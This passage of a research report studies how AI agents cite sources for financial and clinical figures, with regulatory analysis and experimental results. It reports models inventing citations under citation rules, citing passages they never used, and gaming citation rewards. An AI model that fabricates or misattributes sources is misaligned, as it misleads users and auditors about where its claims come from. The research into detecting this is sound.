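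Missing records distort the results even more for two commercial products, Trae Work and DuMate, which supplied only partial traces. The auditor found support for 1% of the claims in one and 12% in the other, although both had used financial data tools. When a log is incomplete, "ungrounded" may mean only that nobody saved the evidence, so it would be unfair to tell a client that the agent made its figures up, or even that it recalled them from memory.

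### Retrieved figures that are false

Requiring retrieval doesn't guarantee that a figure is true either. When a user asked about a chapter of *The Intelligent Investor*, Benjamin Graham's book on choosing shares, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on DSH replied that inflation had averaged about 3% a year from 1915 to 1970. The reading notes it had retrieved contained the same claim. In the book itself, the average for that period is about 2.5%, and 3% is an assumption about future inflation. The 3% claim counts as grounded because it matches the retrieved notes, while a correct 2.5% from memory would not have counted.

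Cases like this, where a refuted claim had support in the trace, make up roughly one in seven of the known errors. Across all the configurations, the auditor refuted 231 grounded claims, and the published rates imply about 1,270 refuted ungrounded claims. For Gemini 4 Argon the two kinds were almost equally common, with 38 grounded and about 45 ungrounded. A rule that rejected every unretrieved figure would have let all 231 grounded errors through. Better sources would help with some of them, since the agent could have looked for the book instead of somebody's notes on it.

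### The FDA on reviewing a recommendation

US law already deals with part of this problem for software that advises doctors. Some of this software doesn't count as a medical device, so its developer doesn't have to meet the requirements for devices. One condition is that a health professional must be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so as not to rely mainly on the software. The FDA, which regulates drugs and devices in the US, explains how it interprets this condition in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, a guidance document dated 29 January 2026. The guidance is non-binding, and developers may satisfy the law in other ways.

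The FDA recommends describing the underlying sources in plain language and making them available to the user, for instance by naming a clinical guideline and its date or version. In one of its examples, software ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies. It identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and points out which ones best match the patient, so it meets the condition. In another example, software ranks treatments for depression in much the same way but doesn't supply the full reports or identify the best-matching studies, so the FDA would regulate it as a device.

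Software for urgent decisions can't meet the condition, however good its citations are, because the doctor wouldn't have time to read them. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

The guidance doesn't discuss figures recalled from training, so how it applies to them has to be inferred. Suppose an agent recommends a heart-failure drug to a doctor, recalls the hazard ratio of 0.71 from training and cites the right PMID. The doctor can open the article and review the result, which seems to be what the FDA cares about, and nothing in the guidance requires the software to have fetched the article first. If a paywall kept the doctor from reading the article, the depression example suggests that the developer would have a problem even if the agent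 had read the whole article.

But the FDA also wants to know which studies and data the software relied on. A developer whose agent recalled 0.71 can't say with confidence that the agent relied on the cited article, because the model may have learned the number from a review or a news story. Retrieving the article would make that claim easier to defend. None of this would apply to an agent that only collects trial results for a financial analyst, since it isn't advising anyone on a patient's care.

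### US rules on investment research

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates American brokerage firms. Its *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports* requires a firm to have written procedures reasonably designed to ensure that "purported facts in its research reports are based on reliable information". Ratings and price targets need a reasonable basis and an explanation of the valuation method. The rule covers written analysis of shares that gives customers enough information for an investment decision. It excludes internal documents and anything sent to fewer than 15 people.

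The phrase "based on" makes the rule stricter than a requirement that facts be true. A firm probably couldn't defend a language model's memory by itself as reliable information, because accuracy varies so much between models and companies. But the duty applies to the firm's procedures, not to the agent. If someone at the firm compares $412 million with the 10-Q before publication, the published fact arguably rests on the filing, even if the agent never retrieved it. By the same reasoning, a firm that publishes unchecked figures from memory may have inadequate procedures even if every figure is right. These are inferences from the wording, as the rule doesn't mention AI.

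A second rule, FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, requires communications to give a sound basis for evaluating the facts. For material sent to institutions or to more than 25 retail investors, firms must also record the source of any statistical table, chart, graph or other illustration. As worded, this record-keeping requirement doesn't cover a number in a sentence or require proof that anyone opened the source while writing. If the $412 million appeared in a table, a record naming the correct 10-Q would probably be enough, even if the agent wrote the figure from memory.

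These record-keeping duties also apply to AI-generated text, as Plyler (2025) explains in *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI*. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists further practices from FINRA's recent advice, such as logging prompts and outputs and recording which model version the firm used and when. If the model recalled a figure instead of retrieving it, the version would show roughly when its training data ended, and so whether the data could have included a restatement.

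FINRA published its 2027 oversight report on 7 December 2026. A quarter of its member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, according to Almazora (2026) in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*. FINRA warns that limited auditability may compound the risks of agents that work with little human validation, and it suggests safeguards including detailed activity logs. Such a log may show that a firm's agent never opened the 10-Q. Neither rule makes that a breach in itself, but the firm would need another way to show what the $412 million was based on. The simplest would be a dated record that a person or program had compared the figure with the filing before the note went out.

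## Whether a citation requirement makes agents look figures up

If a firm's logs show that an agent wrote $412 million without opening the 10-Q, the obvious response is to require a source for every figure, but the agent can meet that requirement without looking the figure up. It might search for the filing because it needs something to cite. It might also write the figure from memory as before and add the name of a filing that probably contains it, which takes less work.

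### Citation instructions without a search tool

The clearest evidence of made-up sources comes from models that couldn't search. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) gave models 36 clinical scenarios about three pairs of easily confused nerve and muscle diseases. They looked up every PubMed ID in the answers and counted it as relevant if the article's title contained one of 30 terms for neuromuscular disease.

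Four models first answered without being told to cite sources, and none gave a relevant PubMed ID (PMID). GPT-4.1 gave two PMIDs, both for articles in other fields, while GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v3 gave none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 89 references in the style of "Wolfe et al., 2016", and a PubMed search for that example returns more than 600 articles.

Three models then received an extra instruction: "You must cite specific PubMed PMIDs for every clinical claim you make."

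| Model | PMIDs given | Relevant | Real article, unrelated field | No such article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 577 | 15.3% | 78.9% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 415 | 11.8% | 79.8% | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 163 | 10.4% | 82.8% | 6.7% |

Sonnet and DeepSeek give the clearest comparison because they answered the same scenarios with and without the citation instruction. Sonnet gave no PubMed IDs without the instruction and 415 with it, of which 49 were relevant. Opus 4.6 was run only with the instruction.

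More than nine in ten of these numbers belonged to real articles, but a made-up number usually would too, because PubMed assigns its numbers roughly in order and most of them are in use. The share that led to relevant articles is still much higher than guessing would produce, so the models evidently remembered some PMIDs. However, an article about muscular dystrophy may be relevant without supporting the particular claim.

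This evidence comes from models that had to satisfy the citation requirement from memory, so it doesn't show that an agent with access to PubMed would behave the same way.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) describes a larger experiment of this kind, again without search. Twelve open models answered 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine under four prompts. The first was the question alone, the second asked for at least two academic citations, and the third asked for a long answer but did not mention sources. The fourth told the model that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation.

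Nine of the models had been trained to follow instructions. An estimated 34% of their answers to the plain question contained at least one fabricated citation, compared with 74% when they were asked for citations. The share was 45% when they were asked for a long answer, so length explains only part of the rise. With more conservative scoring, the share rose from 32% for the plain question to 57% with the request for citations.

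These rates are higher than ordinary work would produce, because a third of the questions had no correct citation and another third concerned obscure works. The models were also small or medium-sized and dated from 2024. Some of the increase came from the models citing more, since each extra citation is another chance to invent one.

Across all twelve models, permission to admit uncertainty reduced the share of answers containing a citation from 68% with the plain question to 32% with the fourth prompt. That should mean fewer invented sources, but it also leaves more claims without a source.

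How well a model can cite from memory depends on the subject. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a test by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression and 28–29% on less familiar disorders. An operator who tests a citation rule on famous trials will therefore overestimate how well it works.

### Supplying the identifiers with the evidence

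Ahmed and colleagues also tried giving a model the PMIDs it needed. They built a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, from PubMed abstracts and curated medical references. GPT-4.1 then answered the 36 scenarios in three ways: from memory, with ten text passages from overlapping sources, and with facts and their PMIDs from the graph.

With the graph, the model cited 203 PMIDs, all of them real and in the right field. In the other two conditions, it gave no verifiable citations. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that traceability requires the graph's structure and that access to documents isn't enough. But the text passages came without identifiers, so the model had no PMIDs to copy. A fairer comparison would have put the PMID above each passage. The experiment shows that a model can copy identifiers accurately when it receives them, and it may not need a graph to do so.

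The study's summary also reports 99% "claim-support agreement", but this is the share of claims that the cited abstracts did not contradict. GPT-4.1, which had also written the answers, compared 200 cited claims with the abstracts of the cited articles and found two contradictions. In one, the abstract gave a figure of 4.2% where the answer said 6%. Only 53% of the claims followed directly from the abstract. The others were on the right topic, but the abstract didn't state them, although the full article might have.

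Only 37% of the claims in the graph-based answers had a PMID beside them. Ahmed and colleagues go too far when they say that every claim is still traceable because the system stores all the evidence it gave the model. The model's instructions also told it to add its own clinical expertise, so an uncited claim could have come from memory and have no support in the stored evidence.

A further test replaced evidence in the graph with 15 false statements. The model still answered correctly in 12 cases, so its answer often didn't depend on the evidence supplied. In one of the two cases where it repeated the false statement, it advised against corticosteroids for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, although they are the standard treatment.

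Abbas and colleagues found that models cite passages they haven't used about as readily as those they have. When the four larger models had the relevant passages but made claims from memory, they still attached citations to between 89% and 100% of those claims. These citations were all wrong because the researchers had changed the value in the passages, so the passages no longer matched what the models remembered.

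Enforcing a citation rule with another language model won't help unless that model can look things up. Three small models rated how verifiable the answers in Ahmed and colleagues' study were. Without access to PubMed, they gave all three kinds of answer averages between 4.3 and 4.6 out of 5. Once they had a report on which PMIDs were real and relevant, they gave the graph-based answers 4.65 and the other two kinds about 1.4.

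### How hard each requirement is to meet from memory

A citation rule is more likely to prompt a search if it requires something the model can't easily remember or guess. The middle column of this table is mostly inference, because no published study seems to have compared these requirements directly.

| What the rule asks for | Can a model supply it from memory? | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|
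| Trial name | Easily | Very little, since a name doesn't identify a document |
| "The company's press release" | Easily | Nothing until someone finds the release |
| NCT number | Sometimes, for well-known trials | Whether the record exists and matches the trial |
| PMID | Sometimes, but often wrongly | Whether the article exists and matches the citation |
| Accession number | Rarely | Whether the filing exists and matches the company, form and period |
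| Exact quotation | Sometimes, for well-known texts | Whether the words appear in the document |
| Identifier of a retrieval made in this run | No, if it is unpredictable | Whether the harness issued it, and what the tool returned |

"Source: company press release" is a plausible citation for almost any quarterly revenue figure, so a rule that accepts it gives an agent no reason to search. An accession number has 18 digits and seldom appears outside EDGAR, so if an agent cites one that leads to the right 10-Q, it very probably found the number through a search. It may not have opened the filing, though, because EDGAR's search results include the number.

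An NCT number is weaker evidence that the agent searched. Articles and press releases about a trial often print its number, so a model could have learned the number together with the result.

An exact quotation is better than a citation alone because it has to include the figure. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked models with search to say whether a named page supported a statement and, if so, to quote the sentence. Fabricated quotations were too rare to analyse. The models could answer that the page didn't support the statement, which probably helped. A model might still quote a sentence from a famous abstract from memory.

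An agent could have written a citation from memory unless the citation includes an identifier created during the run, such as a receipt for a tool call. Even then, the figure itself could have come from memory.

All of this assumes that somebody checks. If nobody does, a made-up accession number is as easy to write as a trial name.

### Instructions to agents that can search

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have given a research agent the same financial or clinical questions with and without a citation requirement and checked the traces to see which figures it had retrieved. The experiment would be fairly simple, since harnesses can already keep the traces. A few studies have tested something similar.

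The closest study is by Walters and colleagues, who used facts that had changed after the models' training ended. In one test, three open models judged 50 claims that an athlete played for a club the athlete had since left. In one condition, the models could search and open pages. In another, they received the athlete's current Wikipedia page. The table shows how many of the outdated claims they accepted.

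| Model | Search | Search, sources requested | Page supplied | Page supplied, sources requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 14 of 50 | 13 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 47 | 13 of 48 | 1 of 50 | 0 of 47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 of 49 | 16 of 50 | 8 of 49 | 12 of 49 |

Asking for sources made almost no difference to the models that had to search. Gemma never opened a page, whether or not the prompt asked for sources, although it made no mistakes when it was given the page. With only about 50 claims per model, the test could easily have missed a small benefit. The claims were also about athletes' clubs rather than financial or clinical figures. A rule that required an accession number or a quotation might have worked better than a general request for sources.

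Agents that search may still not open the pages they find. Walters and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Luna with its own web search. It searched every time but opened a page in only 46% of cases, and otherwise relied on the short extracts in the search results. Across all the models in the controlled tests, 6.4% of answers based only on extracts were out of date, compared with 1.3% of answers that cited a page the model had opened.

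For some figures, the extract shown in search results may be enough. The search results contained the current value for 90% of the finance facts, which included quarterly revenue, but for only 8% of recent changes to drug labels. A rule requiring agents to cite a page they opened is therefore likely to matter more for clinical claims than for a large company's revenue.

Instructions can change how often a model searches, but the model itself seems to matter more. Amani and colleagues used search instructions that outsiders had reverse-engineered from three OpenAI models. They swapped the instructions between the models and gave each combination the same 1,000 prompts from real users.

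| Model | With GPT-5.3's instructions | With GPT-4.1 mini's | With o4-mini's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 140 | 145 | 169 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 407 | 417 | 440 |
| o4-mini | 478 | 640 | 634 |

The numbers are counts of prompts on which the model searched. With GPT-5.3's instructions, o4-mini searched on a quarter fewer prompts, but still on more than three times as many as GPT-5.3 did. An operator who changes models should therefore retest any search or citation rule. These instructions were about when to search, so the experiment doesn't show what a citation rule would do.

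The wording of a question also affects whether an agent searches. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, found that GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for at least 90% of questions about recent news but only 1% of textbook questions. Words such as "latest" or the mention of a year explained part of this difference. On a score from −1 to 1 that rewards searching and then answering correctly, the two models got about 0.84 on news questions with such a cue and 0.57 on those without. An agent may therefore search when an analyst asks for the "latest quarterly revenue" but answer from memory when asked for the hazard ratio in TAMARACK-2.

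Every question in that study included the option "Not enough information to answer". Mistral Small didn't search for 152 of 191 news questions, and it chose this option for 90 of those. That is better than inventing an answer, but the model had a search tool and could probably have found many of the answers. The study didn't test whether removing the option would lead to more searches or more guesses. A sensible instruction would let an agent say it has no source only after it has searched, and the harness can confirm the search from the trace.

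A clinical study suggests that a citation requirement should also specify what kind of source to cite. In *PanCanBench*, Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026) tested three models with search on 40 patient questions about pancreatic cancer whose grading criteria required references. All three searched more than 80% of the time, but GPT-5 met 83% of the criteria that required references, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 52.5%. Nearly all of Claude's links supported its claims, but many led to general web pages instead of the research articles the criteria called for. The study had no comparison without the requirement, so it isn't clear how much of the searching the requirement caused.

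### Making retrieval a condition of citing

An operator can also build the requirement into the harness. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of how search agents choose citations, the agent's instructions require it to search at least once before answering, and it must cite results by identifiers that the search tool returns. *ATTRICITE* (2026), a system that finds the missing reference for a passage, must choose a paper that it retrieved during the run. *Wayfinder* (2026), which learns from an agent's citations where to search, discards any cited identifier that doesn't appear in the tool outputs.

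These rules would get rid of invented sources, such as the web addresses Rao and colleagues found, as long as the tools return only real documents.

An agent required to search only once could look up the company's name and then write 20 figures from memory. The example identifier in *CITECHOICE*'s instructions is "S01", which a model could guess without searching, so the harness should use random identifiers or check each one against the trace. It should also check the log for every figure.

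### Rewarding citations in training

Developers can also encourage citations through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The scoring then has to guard against shortcuts. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a language model scores whether the cited documents contain every step needed to reach the answer. It deducts points for irrelevant citations, because otherwise an agent could score well by citing everything it had retrieved. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), 60% of the citation reward depends on whether the cited text supports the claims and 40% on the format. An agent can therefore earn part of the reward with correctly formatted citations that don't support its claims.

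Rewarding agents for supporting their answers with cited evidence has had mixed effects on the quality of those answers. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) describes training a small search agent with different weights on such a reward. Performance was best at a weight of 0.3 and fell at higher weights, perhaps because training then put less emphasis on finding the right answer.

*DR Tulu* (2025) compares two continuations of the same research agent's training, one with a citation reward and one without. The average score on four benchmarks was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it. The two runs split partway through training, so the reward may already have had its effect before the split.

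Neither comparison measured how many of its figures the agent had looked up. A developer who wanted more look-ups could reward the agent for the share of its figures that pass a log check, but the agent might then learn to open filings it doesn't use.

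## Whether a source check can tell a retrieved figure from a remembered one

A source check gives the same result for a correct figure whether the agent copied it or remembered it, and a log check shows only that the agent had the source available. Researchers test whether an answer depended on its source by changing the source's contents and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Why a remembered answer gets a matching citation

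The distinction between correct and faithful citations comes from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024). If a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that agrees, the citation is correct, but it is faithful only if the page influenced the answer. A model that could produce the answer from its training would tend to cite such a page even if the page had no influence.

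van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined what makes a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, add a citation. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other to see which parts made it start a citation. A match between a name in the question and the same name in the document mattered a great deal. The model's internal representation of its own answer was not among the most decisive parts. They conclude that citing can run in parallel with answering. This was one model answering single-fact questions, but the shortcut would be a poor one for company research, where nearly every passage an agent retrieves names the company.

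Agents that run their own searches can also start from an answer they already have. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. For every model tested, that information came from the model's own reasoning, not a retrieved page, in more than half of the queries.

The search may still have influenced the answers. When the researchers removed every document that supported the right answer, the agents solved an average of 6.2% of the questions within four attempts, compared with 26.1% when they had no tools. They must often have abandoned answers they could have given from memory. If an agent guesses $412 million but would have dropped that figure on finding a different one in the 10-Q, the filing affected the answer even though the guess came first.

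### Changing the value and asking again

The most direct test is counterfactual substitution. Abbas and colleagues replace the value in the retrieved passages with a false one, ask the question again and check which value the model gives. If they changed $412 million to $437 million in every passage and the model still answered $412 million, the figure would have come from memory. They edit the titles as well as the text, and they exclude any value that also appears in the question, since the model could read it there. If the new answer gives neither value, or both, they normally leave the case undecided. The main test used 800 questions per model, with five retrieved passages per question.

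| Model | Claims from memory | Remembered claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

The number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The last column gives the counts that support the earlier finding that the four larger models nearly always cite a source for remembered claims.

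The percentages depend heavily on the false value used. Most of the values were dates, and the standard edit moved a date by 18 to 40 years. With a change of two to five years, the share from memory fell to 4.6% for the 7B Qwen model and 8.5% for the 14B one. With a change of 120 to 200 years, it rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. The test therefore partly measures whether the model treats the edited passage as plausible, and it is sensible for a model not to repeat an absurd date. The results for small changes are probably the better guide to ordinary use.

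The first version of the test had inflated the rates further because it changed the text of each passage but not its title. A model could read the original year in the title and appear to have remembered it. Fixing this cut the rate for the 7B Qwen model from 18.7% to 8.2%.

In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model's answers included the false value from the edited passage, the true value, and a warning that the source looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as based on the passages. The warning would probably be useful to a reader.

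Replacing the figure in the retrieved passages shows what a model does when the passages disagree with its memory. In the original run the two agreed, and the model may have drawn on both. The test can still show whether a different figure in the source would have changed the answer.

### Looking for remembered claims without editing the sources

Substitution requires a new answer for each figure tested, so a detector that needs less computation would be useful. Abbas and colleagues compared ten detectors, treating the substitution results as correct. They scored each one by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen remembered claim a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen claim based on the passages. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

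| What the detector measures | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's output at the disputed value, with and without the passages | 0.79 |
| The same comparison over a whole sentence | 0.67–0.70 |
| The effect of removing or isolating passages | 0.59–0.67 |
| Whether a passage entails the claim | 0.51 |
| The balance between support from memory and from the passages | 0.46 |

Entailment checks, the usual test of whether a passage supports a claim, did no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the model choosing a citation that agrees with its answer. That explanation works for ordinary passages but not for this result, because the edited passages no longer contained the remembered values. For the 7B Qwen model, the cited passage contained the claimed value for none of the 35 remembered claims and for 96.5% of the cited claims based on the passages. Searching the cited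 passage for the value would have separated the two groups almost perfectly.

The experiment shows that these particular entailment models, which are small by current standards, failed to detect a changed number. That is a good reason not to use them on financial figures. The stronger conclusion, that no support check can detect that a correct figure was written from memory, follows from logic alone.

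The best detectors run the model twice and look at the point where it writes the value. One of them uses entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words:

$$\Delta H = H_{\text{without passages}} - H_{\text{with passages}}$$

If the model was already confident without the passages, adding them removes little uncertainty, so $\Delta H$ is small and the detector flags the value as probably remembered. Measurements taken only with the passages present were useless because the detector could not distinguish a remembered value from a copied one.

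The score of 0.79 also depends on giving the detector the specific value to examine. When it had to scan every number in an answer from the 7B Qwen model, its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The detector also needs the model's word probabilities, which companies generally don't provide for closed models.

### Why flagging the suspicious claims failed

The detector responds to whether a model can produce a value from memory, but the model may still take that value from the passage. The 7B Qwen model could produce the value without any passages for 220 of the claims. After the edit, it gave the value in the passages for 191 of those and the remembered value for 29, so a detector that flagged all 220 would be wrong about 191 of them. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) reports a related weakness in a detector that compares whole sentences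 with and without the evidence. The detector's signal is weakest where the model can answer from memory.

A detector would therefore probably flag Apple's revenue often, even when the agent had copied it from the filing, and a small manufacturer's revenue much less often.

Remembered claims are also fairly rare, so even a decent detector produces mostly false flags. For example, if 82 of 1,000 claims come from memory, a detector that catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 25% of the others would produce about 57 correct flags and 230 false ones. An AUROC of 0.79 allows roughly that performance.

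| | From memory | From the passages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 57 | 230 | 287 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 688 | 713 |
| Total | 82 | 918 | 1,000 |

Only one flag in five is right. Whether that is good enough depends on the cost of the two kinds of mistake. If missing a remembered claim costs $c$ times as much as a false flag, flagging is worthwhile when

$$\text{share of flags that are right} > \frac{1}{1+c}$$

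With equal costs, more than half the flags have to be right. In the illustration, $c$ would have to be above 4.

Abbas and colleagues tried flagging different shares of the claims, but at most 45% of any model's flags were correct. When missed claims and false flags counted equally, flagging made the record of where claims came from less accurate. The best result was for the 14B Qwen model. When a missed claim counted five times as much as a false flag, flagging 35% of the claims cut the weighted error total by 46%. A compliance officer might accept that tradeoff, but an analyst who has to deal with every flag probably wouldn't.

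If the analyst responded to a flag by opening the cited 10-Q, that would only confirm that the filing says $412 million. It would be more useful to test only the flagged claims by substitution. In the illustration, this would take 287 repeat runs instead of 1,000 but would miss 25 remembered claims.

### Moving the citation with a few planted words

Another test tries to move the citation without changing the facts. Wallat and colleagues devised it, and Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added a control in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They had a model answer from five passages, with one citation per sentence. They then copied four words from a sentence of the answer to the end of a passage the model hadn't cited for that sentence, and asked the model again.

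In one case, the 7B Qwen model identified Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the experimenters added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

The control is the same run without the planted words. Subtracting its result shows how many of the citations the planting caused. In the main version of the test, the control rate is zero because the control uses the original passages, and the model had already answered from those without citing the chosen one.

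In one version of the test, words were planted in passages the answer already cited for another sentence. The model cited those passages somewhere in its answer in 79–90% of cases after planting, but the control shows that it had cited all of them before, so the planting did not increase citations. Wallat and colleagues ran the original test without a control and reported that a larger model, Command R+, cited the altered passage in 12% to 57% of cases, depending on where they planted the words. Some of those citations may have had nothing to do with the planting.

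Khan and Bhuyan used the test to check whether training an agent to find correct answers also improves its citations. They compared the 7B Qwen model with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it with reinforcement learning, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. The table shows how often planting moved the citation.

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
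|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents did reliably better than the base model. The only statistically clear difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did 3 percentage points worse. The experiment would probably have detected a change of about 7 points, so a small benefit is still possible.

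This result is expected because an agent that finds the right answer and cites the wrong passage gets the full reward. But the agents had learned to search in several steps, and in this test they had to answer from five passages they hadn't chosen. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the NQ questions, compared with 30% for the base model. The agents might cite differently if they could search again.

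Khan and Bhuyan suggest penalising an agent during training whenever it cites a passage because of words planted in it. That might work, though an agent could learn to ignore text added to the end of a passage without getting better at citing what it used. Varying where the words go could reduce this risk.

### Whether a moved citation proves that the source went unused

The test shows that the citation followed the wording, but it can't show where the answer came from because it never changes the fact. The Ledger article was among the passages both times and the answer stayed the same, so the model may have taken the name from the article, from memory or from both.

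Khan and Bhuyan also offer a more charitable explanation. After planting, the altered passage contains some of the claim's words, so a model told to answer from the passages may be trying to comply. This is hard to believe for the cartoon summary, which says nothing about the film, but easier to believe when the altered passage is about the right subject. They didn't check the cases by hand, so nobody knows how often each explanation applies.

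Citations can also change for reasons unrelated to memory. *CITECHOICE* replayed recorded searches by GPT-5.4 and changed one thing at a time. When two pages supported the same fact, presenting one of them with headings and lists instead of continuous prose increased its citations by an average of half a citation per answer. When the model was run again with identical inputs, its decision about whether to cite a page changed 15% of the time. Khan and Bhuyan avoided this randomness by having the model always choose its most probable next word. An operator testing a commercial agent may not have that option and would then need to run each case several times.

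If a citation doesn't change when words are planted in other sources, that is also little evidence that the model retrieved the figure. The model could remember the revenue, identify the 10-Q as the best source and ignore the planted words.

An experimenter has to change the fact in a source to learn whether that source affected the answer. The substitution test does this, but it edits all the passages together and so can't show which one the model used. The experimenter could instead put a different false figure in each document, say $431 million in the 10-Q, $436 million in the earnings release and $427 million in a news story. The experimenter could then trace the number in the answer to its source and compare that source with the citation. However, contradictory documents may change how the model behaves.

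### What a test on filings or trial reports would need

The 2026 substitution and planting experiments used open models of at most 14 billion parameters, passages chosen in advance, and mostly general-knowledge questions. A current agent that searches for company filings could do much better or much worse.

*Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* (Du and Tang, 2025) reports the closest test on filings. Du and Tang gave six commercially hosted models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, short extracts from company filings after replacing every value needed for the answer. For questions about ratios, they recomputed the correct answer from the new values. The models gave the altered answer with adequate evidence 99.7% of the time, and 99.5% of the time when the original values were also present, labelled as belonging to another period, unit or business segment.

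This is good evidence that models seldom let memory override a figure they are given. But the models didn't have to find the figure, and the test covered only 99 questions. They also declined to answer when they received no extract, so the experiment doesn't show which of the original values they remembered. A model that never learned a small company's total assets will follow the filing, regardless of how it treats figures it does remember.

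A better test would therefore start by asking the agent for each figure without tools and encouraging it to guess. The figures it gets right are the ones on which memory and retrieval can conflict. If about 5% of those came from memory, measuring the rate to within 2 percentage points would take roughly 450 usable cases.

The edits would also have to be consistent. Changing revenue from $412 million to $419 million means changing the growth rate, the margins, the regional figures and the XBRL tags. The harness would have to make the same changes in every search extract, earnings release and news story it passes to the agent, or the agent would still see the original number, as it did in the titles. Changing a hazard ratio from 0.71 to 0.79 means changing its confidence interval and the number of events in the abstract, the article and any posted registry results.

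Clumsy edits to the source text would exaggerate how much agents rely on memory. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier studies. In one, which swapped names in the text, models answered from memory 47% of the time. In the other, which supplied fluently written false evidence, models followed the evidence 96% of the time. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence.

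*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial model for trial reports. The study used 203 questions about the results of randomised trials and replaced the treatment, in both the question and the report, with an invented word, another medical treatment, an everyday object or a poison. Nine models mostly kept giving the answer that the trial data supported, even when the substitute was a poison. But the models could not have learned a result for an invented drug, so they had no remembered figure that could conflict with the report. A test of memory should keep the real drug and trial and change the reported result.

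The scoring needs a separate category for answers that leave the figure out. In *When Evidence Changes* (2026), researchers doubled the strength of one pharmacy order in each of 13 patients' records. Agents that reread the records reported the new strength every time, while those working from updated notes did so for only eight or nine patients. In every failure, the facts the agent received included the new strength but its answer did not, so it would be wrong to score these cases as answers from memory.

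The experimenter must also choose between rerunning the whole agent and replaying a recorded run with only the figure changed. A replay, as in *CITECHOICE*, keeps the searches identical, so any change comes from the final answer. But the recording includes the agent's earlier messages, and if one of them mentions $412 million, the experimenter has to edit that too. Rerunning the agent also tests its searching, but it may open different filings the second time, so each case would need several runs with the edit and several without.

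However the experimenter runs the agent, they should separately check any conclusion drawn from the figure. In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) removed a disclosure about a specific risk from each of 20 complete 10-Ks. The model could state the disclosed facts correctly in all 20 cases before the removal, but removing the disclosure had almost no effect on its investment judgment. An agent could likewise copy revenue correctly from the filing and then recommend the shares for reasons unrelated to revenue.

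An operator's logs may already contain some evidence that an agent remembered a figure rather than retrieving it. If an agent searches for "$412 million revenue" before the user or any tool has mentioned that number, it didn't get the number from the filing it later cites.

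## Correctly copied figures that refer to the wrong thing

An agent can copy a number exactly from a genuine filing, cite it correctly and still give a wrong answer, because the number refers to something the user didn't ask about. A check that only confirms the number appears in the filing or the trace will miss this error. A number's binding is what it refers to: the entity, the concept (such as revenue or debt), the period, the unit and the scope (such as one firm or a whole group).

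*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents for this kind of error with 540 questions about 2,163 EDGAR documents. One question was how many Take-Two Interactive shares the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022, including holdings filed by affiliated managers. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which appears in a Form 13F but is the holding of only one firm in the group. The group's total, spread over three firms' filings, was 2,854,645.

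Each number in an agent's answer gets three separate verdicts:

| Check | What it asks | Verdict on the 256 shares |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Do the digits and any arithmetic match the cited source? | Pass, because the filing gives 256 |
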